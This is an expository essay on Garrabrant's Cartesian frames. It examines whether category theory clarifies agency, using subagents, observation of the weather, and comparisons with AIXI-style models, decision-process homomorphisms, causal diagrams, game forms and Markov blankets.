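Pratt's interpretation also doesn't carry over directly to agents. In his interpretation, all the events of the body exist together and only the mind has alternatives, realised one at a time, whereas both sides of a Cartesian frame have alternatives.

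Another passage in the same paper is closer to Garrabrant's theory. Pratt asks whether a Chu space is a game or a player, and suggests that two spaces can be players whose tensor is the game between them. The tensor is also a Chu space, so it can be a player in a larger game, much as a team can be a member of a larger team. Alice has to guard against all of Bob's options at once, which resembles the definition of an ensurable set.

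Pratt valued Chu spaces for their generality. With eight possible values in each cell, they can represent every group, one of the basic structures of algebra. That generality is why so much theory was available. It also helps to explain the spurious environments, because operations that work equally well for groups, topological spaces and minds contain no assumptions about how many people a situation involves.

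Garrabrant knew of Pratt's work on Chu spaces. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* recommends Pratt's guide to papers on the subject, and the 2021 paper for philosophers links to the guide in a footnote. But neither the opening post of the series nor the 2021 paper mentions Pratt's work on mind and body, and the paper's bibliography contains nothing by Pratt. Despite the resemblance, there is no sign that this work influenced the choice of category theory.

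## Does the categorical language make agency clearer or harder to see?

Subagents are a good test of the categorical language. Representing them was one of Garrabrant's aims, and the theory of Chu spaces did not include them. He defined them in three ways, one of them purely categorical. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, the sixth post in the series, uses "subagent" for two relationships. A football player is a subagent of the team, and an agent that has committed itself not to do something is a subagent of the agent it was before.

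### Three definitions of a subagent

The football team is Garrabrant's own example, and a small version of it fits in a table. Suppose a player passes left or right while a teammate runs left or right. If the directions match, the team attacks on that side, and if they don't, it loses the ball. The opponents cover one side, and the team scores if it attacks on the other. The worlds record only whether there is a goal (G) or not (N). The team's frame D is:

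| Team | cover left | cover right |
|---|---|---|
| attack left | N | G |
| attack right | G | N |
| lose the ball | N | N |

In the player's frame C, the teammate is part of the environment:

| Player | runs left, cover left | runs left, cover right | runs right, cover left | runs right, cover right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass left | N | G | N | N |
| pass right | N | N | G | N |

The **currying definition** takes its name from the practice of splitting a function of several inputs into steps. C is a subagent of D if there is a frame Z, whose "worlds" are the options of D's agent, such that playing Z and then D gives a frame equivalent to C. Here Z is the game inside the team:

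| Z | runs left | runs right |
|---|---|---|
| pass left | attack left | lose the ball |
| pass right | lose the ball | attack right |

The pass and the run determine the team's action, which together with the opponents' action determines the score. Garrabrant describes Z as a zoomed-in picture of the player among teammates, and C as the zoomed-out picture that also includes rival teams and referees.

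Under the **covering definition**, C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some column f of D satisfy h(f) = e. One such morphism describes the case where the teammate runs left. Its forward function sends "pass left" to "attack left" and "pass right" to "lose the ball", and its backward function adds "runs left" to whatever the opponents do. This morphism covers the first two columns of the player's frame, and a similar one for "runs right" covers the other two.

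The categorical definition needs one more frame, ⊥, in which the agent can pick any world and the environment has a single option. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, that is, if it is the composite of a morphism from C to D and a morphism from D to ⊥. In the football example, a morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to a column of C, which fixes everything outside the player and sends each pass to the resulting world. If the morphism factors through D, the pass determines what the team does, and what the team does determines the score. So the definition requires that the player affect the score only through the team.

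The three definitions agree for the following reasons:

1. A morphism from C to ⊥ is a column e of C, and a morphism from D to ⊥ is a column f of D. Composing the second with a morphism (g, h) from C to D gives the column h(f). "Every morphism factors" therefore means the same as "every column is some h(f)", which is the covering definition.
2. Given the covering definition, we can build Z by taking C's options as rows and all the morphisms from C to D as columns, with g(a) in the cell for a and (g, h). Playing Z and then D gives the worlds g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f), which are the columns of C, perhaps with repetitions.
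3. Given a suitable Z, each of its columns is a morphism from C to D, apart from some bookkeeping for duplicates, and together these morphisms cover C.

The Z from step 2 may not be the game the team is really playing. If we merge the duplicate columns of the player's frame, there are seven morphisms from it to the team's frame, so this Z has seven columns where the story has two. In one of them, the teammate always runs to wherever the ball is going. The proof still works because the extra columns lead only to situations already in the player's frame, but we can't use the columns to tell how the team works internally.

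Garrabrant says he optimized the categorical definition of a subagent for elegance, the currying definition for being easy to understand in terms of agency, and the covering definition for ease of use. He concedes that, at a glance, the categorical definition probably doesn't look as if it has anything to do with subagents.

### The argument from brevity

He nevertheless uses the categorical definition to support a philosophical claim. He argues that we should think of team membership and commitment primarily as one concept, partly because the definition is so simple. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild likewise find it interesting that a notion built to relate individuals to groups extends so easily to one agent before and after a commitment.

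The definition covers both. When the agent of C1 commits to carrying the umbrella, only the row (ur, us) remains, and one morphism to C1 accounts for both columns. The corresponding Z has one column because no teammate affects the outcome.

A short definition is some evidence that it describes a single concept, because a definition that lumps two unrelated things together usually needs an "or" and is longer than the definition of either one. The language also wasn't designed to make the definition short, since mathematicians had settled on the morphisms of Chu spaces, and on ⊥, for other purposes.

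But the definition is short only in the language of category theory. Garrabrant discusses a similar problem in his later work on factored sets. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Call it "bleen" if it is blue and 0, or green and 1, and "grue" otherwise. To us "bleen" is the complicated word, but someone who grew up with "bleen" and "grue" would have to define "blue" as "bleen and 0, or grue and 1". So brevity counts as evidence only if we already have a reason to think that category theory has the right basic words for agency, which is the point in dispute.

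The categorical language can distinguish team members from other subagents with a definition as short as the one that groups them with commitments. The new definition replaces "every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D" with "every morphism from 1_W to D factors through C". The frame 1_W is the bystander's frame with a column for every world, so the morphisms from it to D correspond to D's options. The football player meets this condition because every option of the team results from some pass together with some behaviour of the teammate. The agent committed to its umbrella fails it because the option n would have to come from a morphism that turns (ur, us) into (nr, ns), and there is none. Garrabrant proves that both conditions hold exactly when C is a member of the team D.

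A theorem from later in the series is a better argument for the general concept. Garrabrant shows that C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a member of some team that we can get from D by a commitment. He imagines a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football. Choosing football is a commitment, and Alice the football player is a member of the committed group. To prove the theorem, we take the frame Z from the currying definition and delete from D every option that never appears in Z, which leaves a team with C as a member. The general relation thus combines the two special ones, which is a good reason to have a word for it, though it does not make them a single concept.

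### What a category theorist would have expected

Category theory already has a standard notion of a part, called a subobject. A subobject of D is, roughly, an object with a monomorphism into D, and a monomorphism is the categorical counterpart of a one-to-one function. In the comments on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, a reader very experienced in category theory, though not in Chu spaces, compared subobjects with Garrabrant's subagents. According to the reader's calculation, a morphism between frames is a monomorphism when its forward function never merges two options and its backward function reaches every column. If so, every subobject is a subagent, but some subagents aren't subobjects.

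If a single backward function reaches every column of C, then every column of C is a column of D with some rows missing. So, apart from duplicates, a subobject of D is D after a commitment. This leaves out the football player, who isn't a subobject of the team because the player's frame has three distinct columns and the team's has only two, and a function from two columns can't reach all three.

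The ready-made concept therefore covers only one of Garrabrant's two cases. The reader suspected that he had said "subagent" instead of "subframe" to avoid that concept, and remarked that he had clearly chosen a definition that reflected what he wanted to express. That is to his credit, but it further weakens the argument from brevity. He wanted a definition that included teams and found a short one, but nothing in the category singled it out. The category's usual notion of a part would have kept teams and commitments separate.

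The reader also noticed an odd case, the frame ⊤, whose agent has one option and whose environment has none. There is no morphism from ⊤ to an ordinary frame, so it isn't a subobject of one. But it is a subagent of every frame, because it has no columns to cover.

### Two agents that are each part of the other

Ordinarily, if one thing is part of another and the other is part of it, they are the same thing. Subagents don't obey this rule, which surprised Garrabrant. His example is a choice between cake and pie. Alice leads a team of two, and she can choose either dessert or leave the decision to Bob:

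| Alice | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| choose cake | cake | cake |
| choose pie | pie | pie |
| let Bob decide | cake | pie |

The team's frame has one column, with a row for cake and a row for pie. Alice is a member of the team, so she is its subagent. Her own frame has two columns and a third row, whose result depends on Bob. If she commits to deciding for herself, she gives up that row, which makes the two columns identical. Merging them gives the team's frame. The team is therefore equivalent to Alice after a commitment, so it is a subagent of Alice. Alice's original frame isn't equivalent to the team's, because the team has no option whose result depends on Bob.

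The loop depends on grouping membership and commitment together. We go up from Alice to the team by membership and come back down by commitment. Commitments alone can't produce such a loop between finite frames, because any commitment that makes a difference leaves the agent with fewer distinct rows.

The loop also depends on the worlds recording only the dessert. If they also recorded who chose it, there would be four worlds, and the team could bring about any of them. Alice's frame has no column that contains both "Bob chose cake" and "Bob chose pie", so the team would no longer be a subagent of Alice. This makes the example less alarming, because if only the dessert matters, Alice without the option to delegate can do everything the team can.

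Garrabrant compares letting Bob decide to a mixed strategy, where Bob is a random bit that the environment can't see. He conjectured that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when we can turn one into the other by adding and removing options of roughly this kind. He had no simple description of all the cases, and he found an infinite example where the same claim fails. This is a real gap in a relation meant to express "part of", and readers can't see it from the one-line definition.

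### The same idea without morphisms

On AXRP, Garrabrant explained how he would express subagents in finite factored sets, where an agent's choice is a partition and there are no morphisms. In the categorical definition, ⊥ stands for the world, and "every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D" becomes "D screens off C from the world", meaning that once we know what D does, knowing what C does gives us no more information about the world.

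He illustrated this with a team that has internal discussions and an official output. If the discussions never leave the team's channels, someone who knows the output can ignore them. Similarly, if we know that the football team attacked on the left, learning which way the player passed doesn't help us predict the score.

Garrabrant's translation of the definition into a different theory is the best reply to the worry that the concept is an artefact of its notation, because the idea survives there in a sentence that a newcomer can follow. He translated the opaque version, which uses "factors through". That phrase has the same structure as "screens off", since in both the superagent stands between the subagent and the world. The currying definition obscures this structure with the construction of Z. An elegant definition can be worth having even if few readers understand it at first, because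 it may be the easiest to translate into other theories.

The translation is not exact, however. Screening off is symmetric, so if D screens off C from the world, it also screens off the world from C. The new definition doesn't specify which of the two is the agent. In Cartesian frames the relation has a direction, and Garrabrant thought the translation might lose something. Filan suggested restricting which partitions count as agents, but Garrabrant preferred definitions that don't require that decision. Garrabrant's explanation also covered only teams, so it supports the idea that a team stands between its members and the world, but not the claim that commitments belong under the same concept.

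### Readers and checkers

Rohin Shah devoted an issue of the Alignment Newsletter to the Cartesian frames series. One of his checks on a foundational theory is whether he can explain its key results without esoteric notation, and he thought Cartesian frames did very well on this. He hadn't read most of the proofs, but he could reconstruct informal arguments for many of the theorems, which he found convincing, though less so than proofs.

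The exception was the general definition of a subagent, which he found so unintuitive that he left it out and explained the two relationships separately. In his example, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If she commits to eating out, the remaining agent only picks a restaurant. If the environment makes the first decision instead, the remaining agent is the part of Alice that carries out whichever plan it receives. Readers of the newsletter could learn both relationships without learning that a single definition was meant to cover them. This is only one reader's judgement, but it concerns the definition whose simplicity Garrabrant had offered as evidence.

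Other readers also had trouble, though not always with category theory. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the series appeared, didn't understand the idea the first few times he read the mathematics. He understood it after seeing some examples and thinking about them, and he came to value it highly, even as a way of looking at his own life. He was reviewing the opening post, which is mostly about matrices, so the unfamiliar abstraction would have been difficult for him even without morphisms.

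The complaints about later posts are more about the notation. One reader wanted a single place to look up the small frames 0, 1, null, ⊤ and ⊥, and a reviewer of the drafts had made a private sheet of mnemonics with emoji. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* met the same need by collecting the formal definitions on one page, with the three definitions of a subagent side by side.

People who checked the mathematics have given a different kind of evidence. In the comments on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample to Garrabrant's claim about which sets the sum of two agents controls, which led Garrabrant to delete the claim. Garrabrant replied that early versions of the theory dealt only with what agents can ensure, and that control came much later. The claim does hold for ensuring, so it was easy to assume that it would also hold for control.

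Kumar's formalisation of the theory in HOL was a demanding test because it could not rely on intuition. His set-up required the objects of a category to form a set, but there are too many Cartesian frames to form a set if their agents can be infinite. Kumar asked whether restricting the theory to finite frames would lose much. Garrabrant thought it wouldn't, since he had mostly been imagining finite cases, though he might want infinite ones later to represent mixed strategies.

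Kumar pointed out another limit, unrelated to HOL. Suppose the possible worlds in W could include every Cartesian frame over W. We could then encode each subset of W as a frame with that subset as its agent, so W would have at least as many elements as subsets, which Cantor's theorem rules out. A world therefore can't contain every possible description of how to divide it up, which matters for a theory about agents that reason about a world they are part of. This problem arises in plain set theory, so the categorical language doesn't cause it.

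Checking the definitions of observability turned up two edge cases. One definition fails if there are no possible worlds, so Garrabrant ruled that out. The other case is null, the frame in which neither side has any options. When there is more than one possible world, null's agent observes a partition under one definition but not under another that was supposed to be equivalent. The fix was an exception for agents with no options. Two steps in the proofs also needed new arguments, which Shah helped with.

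The categorical language brings in empty frames, such as those where the agent has no options, and every general theorem then has to cover them. Someone working only with examples about umbrellas and football would have no reason to ask what an agent with no options can observe. But some empty frames have a role in the category. For example, the frame with no agent options and one environment option is the sum of no frames, just as zero is the sum of no numbers. The corrections needed to handle empty frames were small and did not change the results for ordinary agents.

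### Eight ways to observe the weather

The definitions Kumar was checking also show the categorical language at its best. Near the end of the series, Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observing a finite partition, such as the division of worlds into rainy and sunny. They form four pairs, each describing observation differently.

The first pair of definitions is about policies. One applies the original definition to each part of the partition. The other requires that, for every way of assigning an option to each part, a single option carries out the assignment. The umbrella frame C2 has four options and two kinds of weather, so there are 16 assignments, and each matches one of the four options. For example, "u↔r if it rains, n if it's sunny" has the same results as u↔r. These definitions use no category theory.

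The second pair, the additive definitions, splits the agent by situation. An agent observes the weather if its frame is equivalent to a product of a frame that contains only rainy worlds and a frame that contains only sunny ones. In the constructive version, we get these frames by deleting columns. C2 is the product of the rain-only and sun-only umbrella frames, so it passes. The agent of each smaller frame has a promise about the weather and never has to consider the alternative. (Garrabrant states the condition "contains only rainy worlds" with the subagent relation. A frame contains only worlds in S exactly when its agent is a subagent of one that can pick any world in S.)

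The third pair, the multiplicative definitions, treats the same agent as a team. One member decides what to do about the umbrella if it rains, and the other decides what to do if it's sunny. Each is powerless in the other's weather, meaning that its choice makes no difference there. The member responsible for rain has this frame:

| Rain member | rain | sun, other takes umbrella | sun, other leaves it |
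|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | ns |
| n | nr | us | ns |

The member responsible for sun has the same frame with rain and sun swapped. The tensor of the two frames has four joint options. If we fill in a grid of these options as we did for the lamp, only two versions fit both frames, one for rain and one for sun. The result is C2, with no spurious environments.

Garrabrant connects these two pairs of definitions to an old disagreement in decision theory. An *updateful* agent that sees rain treats the sunny worlds as if they didn't exist, as in the additive definitions. An *updateless* agent still considers every world and acts as the part of itself whose choices matter only when it rains, as in the multiplicative definitions. Because the definitions are equivalent, the two views agree when observation is perfect.

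He prefers the updateless version, although it is more complicated, because it handles approximate observation better. Suppose a friend who can predict what you would do in the rain lets that prediction slightly influence a sunny day. Your choice in the rain then has a small effect on sunny worlds. The updateless version can treat your rainy-day self as a team member who is almost powerless in the sun, but a frame that has deleted the sunny worlds cannot represent the effect.

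The last pair uses the round trip that turned C1 into C2. An agent observes the weather if moving the weather into the agent and back out produces a frame equivalent to the original. Garrabrant suggested that a weaker condition, based only on the second half of the trip, might better fit the ordinary idea of observation.

The language helps here, because it would be hard to guess from the definition by policies alone that seeing the weather amounts to being a team whose members act in different weather, or that this agrees with the updateful picture. The operations on frames give each picture an exact form, so we can prove that they agree. But the clarity comes mostly from the operations, which we can carry out on matrices. Morphisms enter mainly as the environments of the tensor and as a way to prove that frames are equivalent. Shah's summary explains all the families in ordinary words,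 so the ideas don't need the notation once someone has found them.

The last pair also helped Garrabrant define observation at a time. In his example, Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second, and Yosef chooses the third. Yosef can see Zoe's digit before he picks the last one, but it isn't observable in his frame because his first digit can't depend on it. If we move his first digit into the environment, Zoe's digit becomes observable. His frame then has 16 rows instead of eight, because he needs a policy for the third digit that covers all four combinations of the first two. As time passes, Yosef controls less of the number but can respond to more of it. Garrabrant proves that moving successive choices into the environment this way never adds to what an agent controls or takes away from what it observes.

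## How well would formalisms without category theory have done?

Garrabrant wanted to replace the input–output model behind AIXI, and he drew on causal diagrams and game theory to do it. None of these three formalisms requires category theory, and neither does the Markov blanket, a statistical definition of a boundary that other researchers have applied to the same problem. His aims suggest five criteria for judging each formalism: whether it allows several ways of splitting one world into agent and environment, subagents, levels of description, a notion of time that is derived rather than assumed, and a way to compare two splits.

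### Functions of histories

In the input–output model, an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward (together called a percept), and the cycle repeats. As in the theory of plasticity and empowerment, both sides are functions of the history so far. The agent's policy gives a probability for each possible next action, and the environment gives a probability for each possible next percept based on the history and the latest action. Together they determine the probability of every history. Partially observable decision processes, in which the agent sees only part of the world's state, are the special case where a hidden process with states generates the observations and rewards (Majeed and Hutter, 2018, *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*).

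We can turn this model into a Cartesian frame by taking policies as rows, environments as columns and histories as worlds. Suppose the actions are u and n, the percepts are r and s, and nothing is random. If the percept comes first, there are two environments, one for each kind of weather, and four policies, one for each way of assigning an action to each percept. The result is C2. If the action comes first, there are two policies and four environments, because the weather may now depend on the umbrella. The result is the mirror image of C2, and two of its four columns are "rain if and only if umbrella" and "sun if and only if umbrella". To get C1, we have to assume that the weather does not depend on the umbrella, which removes these two columns.

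In longer interactions, many rows coincide. Suppose the agent acts, receives a percept and acts again, with two possibilities at each step. A policy specifies a first action and a second action for each of the four histories that could precede it, so there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 policies. But two of those histories begin with an action that the policy doesn't take, so its instructions for them have no effect. Merging duplicates leaves eight rows, as in Yosef's frame for the three-digit number.

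The frame leaves out most of what AIXI uses to make decisions, since it has no rewards and no weights on its columns. It also treats each history as a bare label, so we can recover the order of events only if we can work it out from the pattern of the matrix. If policies or environments are random, each cell has to hold a probability distribution over histories, and the frame then counts "rain with probability 0.50" and "rain with probability 0.51" as unrelated worlds.

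### Moving the boundary

The input–output model can describe several agents in one world. Meulemans and colleagues start with an environment that takes everyone's actions and gives everyone a percept. Fixing the policies of all the agents but one leaves that agent's "personal environment". For the lamp, fixing Bob's policy gives one column of Alice's frame, and vice versa. Garrabrant does the same regrouping with frames, but the input–output version works only for agents that the modeller has listed in advance.

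The boundary of a single agent can also move. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from screen images shrunk by a preliminary step. That step can count as part of either the environment or the agent. The program behaves identically either way, but the theory of its behaviour may differ.

In his smallest example, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner predicts 0.5 in both. If a step that merges the two situations belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, so the prediction is exactly right. If that step belongs to the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under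 the second, which is uninformative because rewards here are never negative.

Jiang shows that the optimal policy and its expected reward depend on the boundary, while the expected reward of a fixed policy doesn't. Frames make this easy to see. An agent that receives the full screen has every policy available to one that receives the shrunken screen, and usually more. A fixed policy is a row in both frames, with the same results in each, but the best row depends on which rows the frame contains. Jiang goes beyond this comparison of options by proving performance guarantees whose assumptions hold or fail regardless of where we draw the boundary.

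*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) builds on Jiang's work to argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a reference frame. The frame has four parts: a boundary, a choice of variables for deciding whether the system causes its own actions, a standard for what counts as having a goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal, so we need a principle to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones. Adaptation is just as ambiguous, because the option u↔r changes the umbrella with the weather but is itself a fixed rule.

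The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to future work. They don't cite Cartesian frames, which already formalize the first part and, through observability, some of the fourth. But Cartesian frames don't represent goals or where an action originates. Category theory wouldn't supply these, because they require information that isn't in the matrix.

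### Putting the agent inside the world

Some successors of AIXI begin with a probability distribution over whole histories, including the agent's own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter define two maps that relate such distributions to the usual split. The first, which they call "dual", combines a policy and an environment into a distribution over histories. This map is the function · of a Cartesian frame whose worlds are distributions, and is unrelated to the dual frame. The second, "env", recovers an environment from a distribution by calculating how likely each percept is, given the history and the latest action. It requires every history to have positive probability. We then derive the split from the distribution, although we still have to know which symbols are actions.

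Wyeth and Hutter use these maps to study "joint AIXI", which predicts its actions and percepts with a single universal distribution. Ordinary AIXI weights a hypothesis by how well it predicts percepts, given the actions. Joint AIXI also weights it by how well it predicts the actions, which can interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action before it, there is a sequence of actions for which the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero. In the same environment, the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns to them never falls below a fixed positive value.

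The troublesome sequence must be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce it. They also show that if the distribution is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, it can learn any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions are. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem. Cartesian frames avoid the difficulty only because they include no theory of learning.

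Meulemans and colleagues remove the barrier between agent and environment by giving agents beliefs about "universes", each of which specifies the behaviour of both the agent and its surroundings. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about its twin's choice, and therefore cooperate. A frame with the columns "twin cooperates" and "twin defects" includes two outcomes that never happen, in which the twins act differently. We could instead use a single column in which the twin always matches the agent, but then we would have to know in advance that their choices match, whereas agents with beliefs about universes can learn this.

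The main theorem of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires that each agent's initial beliefs give the true universe positive probability. This is hard to arrange, because changing one agent's beliefs changes its behaviour, and the other agents' beliefs then have to include that new behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues resolve this circularity by constructing a class of hypotheses that contains its own optimal agents. When the theorem's condition holds, the agents' behaviour converges to a kind of equilibrium in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Neither the construction nor the theorem needs category theory, and the theory of Cartesian frames contains no comparable result about what agents end up doing.

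### Homomorphisms of decision processes

The theory of decision processes also has structure-preserving maps. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another that depend only on the current state and action. A **homomorphism** from a detailed process to a simpler one sends each state s to a state e(s), and each action a available in s to an action g_s(a). Both maps must reach everything in the simpler process. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, give the two conditions:

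1. Corresponding actions earn the same reward.
2. The probability of moving to a simple state equals the total probability of moving to any of the detailed states that e sends to it.

A corridor has a left room, a middle room and a right room. Entering the middle room earns a prize and ends the game. We can merge the left and right rooms into one state, "side". In the left room, g sends "go right" to "inward", and in the right room, it sends "go left" to "inward". The best policy in the simple process is to go inward, which translates back to going right from the left room and left from the right room.

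Ravindran and Barto, who proposed these homomorphisms in 2001, proved that the translation works in general. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) presents their result that an optimal policy for the simple process becomes an optimal policy for the detailed one if we divide each simple action's probability equally among the detailed actions that correspond to it.

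Both functions here run forward, but a morphism of Cartesian frames needs one to run backward so that no column of the target, such as the meteor, is left out. A homomorphism prevents such omissions by requiring its functions to reach everything in the target. If we impose the same requirement on two forward functions between frames, they can only merge duplicate rows and columns. We can therefore use homomorphisms to determine when two problems are the same apart from redundant detail, but not when one agent is stronger than another.

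They also help with Savage's problem of small worlds, which Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild hoped frames would address. A homomorphism between decision processes guarantees that the best policy in the simple description is also best in the detailed one. The functor that coarsens a frame gives no information about which acts are best, since frames have no utilities.

Later work has weakened the condition. Majeed and Hutter define homomorphisms on history–action pairs, so the definition applies to the general input–output model. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid can treat cells on opposite sides of a diagonal as mirror images. They then reverse the effects of "up" and "down" in one cell and adjust the rewards to compensate. The cell no longer behaves like its mirror image, but each action still has the same long-run value as its counterpart. They prove that merging history–action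 pairs with nearly equal values still gives a nearly optimal policy. The guarantee is weaker if we know only that the histories, not the actions, have equal values.

Zhao and colleagues let each simple state stand for a probability distribution over detailed states. For a given policy, taking a step in the simple process and then filling in the details must give the same result as filling in the details first and then taking a step in the detailed process. The value of a simple state is then the average value of the detailed states under its distribution. Like the equation for a morphism of frames, this condition requires two ways of computing a result to agree.

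A formalism can have useful maps without the language of category theory. For example, homomorphisms of decision processes compose, and each process has an identity homomorphism, so the processes and their homomorphisms already form a category. The language adds standard questions about those maps, such as whether the category has products or is self-dual, but nobody needed to ask them to prove the theorems about optimal policies.

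### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. The umbrella example needs two nodes, one for the weather and one for the umbrella, with no arrow between them in C1 and an arrow from the weather to the umbrella in C2. To recover the frames, we let the agent choose the rule by which its node depends on its inputs. Without an arrow, the only rules are "always u" and "always n", which are the rows of C1. With the arrow, there are four rules, which are the rows of C2. The diagram shows directly that the agent sees the weather and that the weather comes first, both of which Garrabrant wanted to derive.

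Pearl's method derives such facts when we have enough data about the right variables. Garrabrant's main objection, as he explained on AXRP, is that the method works poorly when one variable is an abstract copy of another.

Suppose we record the weather in detail, as drizzle, downpour or sun, and also record whether it rains. The second variable is a function of the first. The agent usually carries an umbrella when it rains, with occasional mistakes that don't depend on the kind of rain. The data then contain two independences:

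- Once we know whether it rains, the detailed weather tells us nothing more about the umbrella.
- Once we know the detailed weather, whether it rains tells us nothing more about the umbrella, because we know that already.

No causal diagram on these three variables explains both independences. If an arrow connects two variables, the diagram doesn't imply that they are independent, whatever else we know. So the first independence rules out an arrow between the detailed weather and the umbrella, and the second rules out an arrow between rain and the umbrella. But with neither arrow, the umbrella would have nothing to do with the weather.

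We could solve this by dropping one of the weather variables. Garrabrant objects that agents need both levels, because they act on simplified models of the world they are in. In the interview, Filan gave the example of a Go player who predicts what will happen after a move. The prediction influences the move, and the move influences what happens. If the prediction is also an abstract version of what happens, and we draw an arrow from the detailed version to the abstract one, we get a loop, which causal diagrams don't allow.

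Garrabrant would draw that arrow the other way, if at all, because he thinks a coarse description should never come later than a refined description of the same thing. He also described himself as a non-realist about variables. If two variables carry exactly the same information, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable depends on.

Newcomb's problem shows when a formalism has to distinguish a player from a prediction of that player. If the predictor is perfect and the player can't see its reasoning, one variable for the player's choice can determine both what is in the boxes and what the player does. If the player can partly simulate the predictor, the player's own computation has to contain a prediction of the player. That prediction must leave something out, so the formalism has to keep it separate from the full computation.

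Frames avoid the first difficulty because they have no nodes. The detailed weather and the rain are both functions of the possible world, and neither has to be the "real" variable. This advantage comes from starting with a set of worlds and doesn't depend on Garrabrant's morphisms. Frames do less well on loops, since they assume that the agent can choose freely and don't model how its predictions influence its choice. We can also connect causal models at different levels without putting both levels in one diagram. One way is to map the states of a detailed model to those of a coarse one and require that intervening and then simplifying give the same result as simplifying and then intervening.

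### Games with outcomes in the cells

Game theory is the closest alternative. If we replace the payoffs in a normal-form game with outcomes, we get what game theorists call a game form, and a two-player game form is a Cartesian frame.

A game form with more than two players contains many frames. We can choose any group of players and take their joint strategies as rows and everyone else's as columns. In the vote on whether to have a party, the frame for Jack and Kate's team has four rows and two columns, one for each of Luke's possible votes. This is the correct team frame, without the tensor's four spurious environments, because the game form specifies from the start that there are three voters and that the majority decides.

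Game theorists also had counterparts of several of Garrabrant's definitions. They merge duplicate strategies to get the "reduced" normal form. They call a group "effective" for a set of outcomes if it has a joint strategy that guarantees the set, which is the definition of ensurable. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (1993), Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels gave a condition for recognising information in an unlabeled table. For any two of a player's strategies, there must be a third that matches the first against some of the opponents' strategies and the second against the rest. This is very close to the definition of observable, and they used it for the same purpose, to recover a game tree's structure from its table.

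The categorical treatment adds maps between different tables. The matrix, the transposition, the merging of duplicates, and the basic ideas of ensuring and observing don't depend on it. Game theory has no standard way to say that the agent in one table is at least as strong as the agent in another when both the options and the circumstances differ. A morphism expresses this and keeps track of what would have happened under other options. The maps also characterise the sum and the product and make up the environments of the tensor, so we can combine two agents without first describing a larger game that contains both.

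Garrabrant complained that game theory can't represent agents that overlap. Groups of players can overlap, since Kate can be on one team with Jack and another with Luke, but each group consists of whole players from a fixed list. A department that shares some of its decisions with the rest of a company isn't such a group unless the modeller first splits those decisions among separate players.

### Boundaries as statistical screens

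A **Markov blanket** is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets. If V describes the inside of a system, E the outside and B the boundary, then B is a Markov blanket when V and E are independent given B. Once we know the state of the boundary, we can learn nothing more about the outside by observing the inside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to a theory of living systems.

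The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), refined the idea for living systems in general, including organisms and humanity as a whole. He divides the boundary into a passive part P, through which the environment influences the system, and an active part A, through which the system influences the environment. He calls the inside V the "viscera". The whole state of the world at each moment is then a combination of V, A, P and E. Two numbers measure how well the boundary works:

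- **Infiltration** is the information that E gives about the next state of V and A, beyond what V, A and P already give.
- **Exfiltration** is the information that V gives about the next state of P and E, beyond what A, P and E already give.

Suppose it rains each day with probability one half. A robot that learns about rain only through its camera has no infiltration. If the camera is broken and damp sets a bit in the robot's memory whenever it rains, infiltration is one bit a day. If both measures are zero, the boundary is a perfect "directed" Markov blanket. Critch expects real boundaries to be approximate, so the measures can be small without being zero. He also requires that the system make decisions that help preserve its boundary, which distinguishes an organism from an arbitrary region with a wall around it.

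Critch compares his definition to a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent split into boundary and viscera. He adds a separation between perception and action and a measure of how far a proposed boundary is from being a real one, both of which frames lack. But he takes time and the direction of influence as given, whereas Garrabrant wanted to derive them.

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Garrabrant calling this work his favourite among the things he had recently read on LessWrong. But in *Boundaries vs Frames*, his reply to Critch, he distinguished boundaries, which divide up the objects in a world, from frames, which factor the set of states those objects can be in.

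Three cells that can each be on or off show how much boundaries and frames differ. A boundary can separate one cell from the other two in only three ways. But the cells have eight joint states, which we can arrange into a two-by-four grid in 8! / (2! × 4!) = 840 essentially different ways. Three of these arrangements come from boundaries. In most of the others, the row and the column correspond to facts about several cells at once, such as whether an even number are on. Frames are therefore far more flexible, but almost all of the extra ways to divide the world look arbitrary, and the definition of a frame doesn't pick out the sensible ones.

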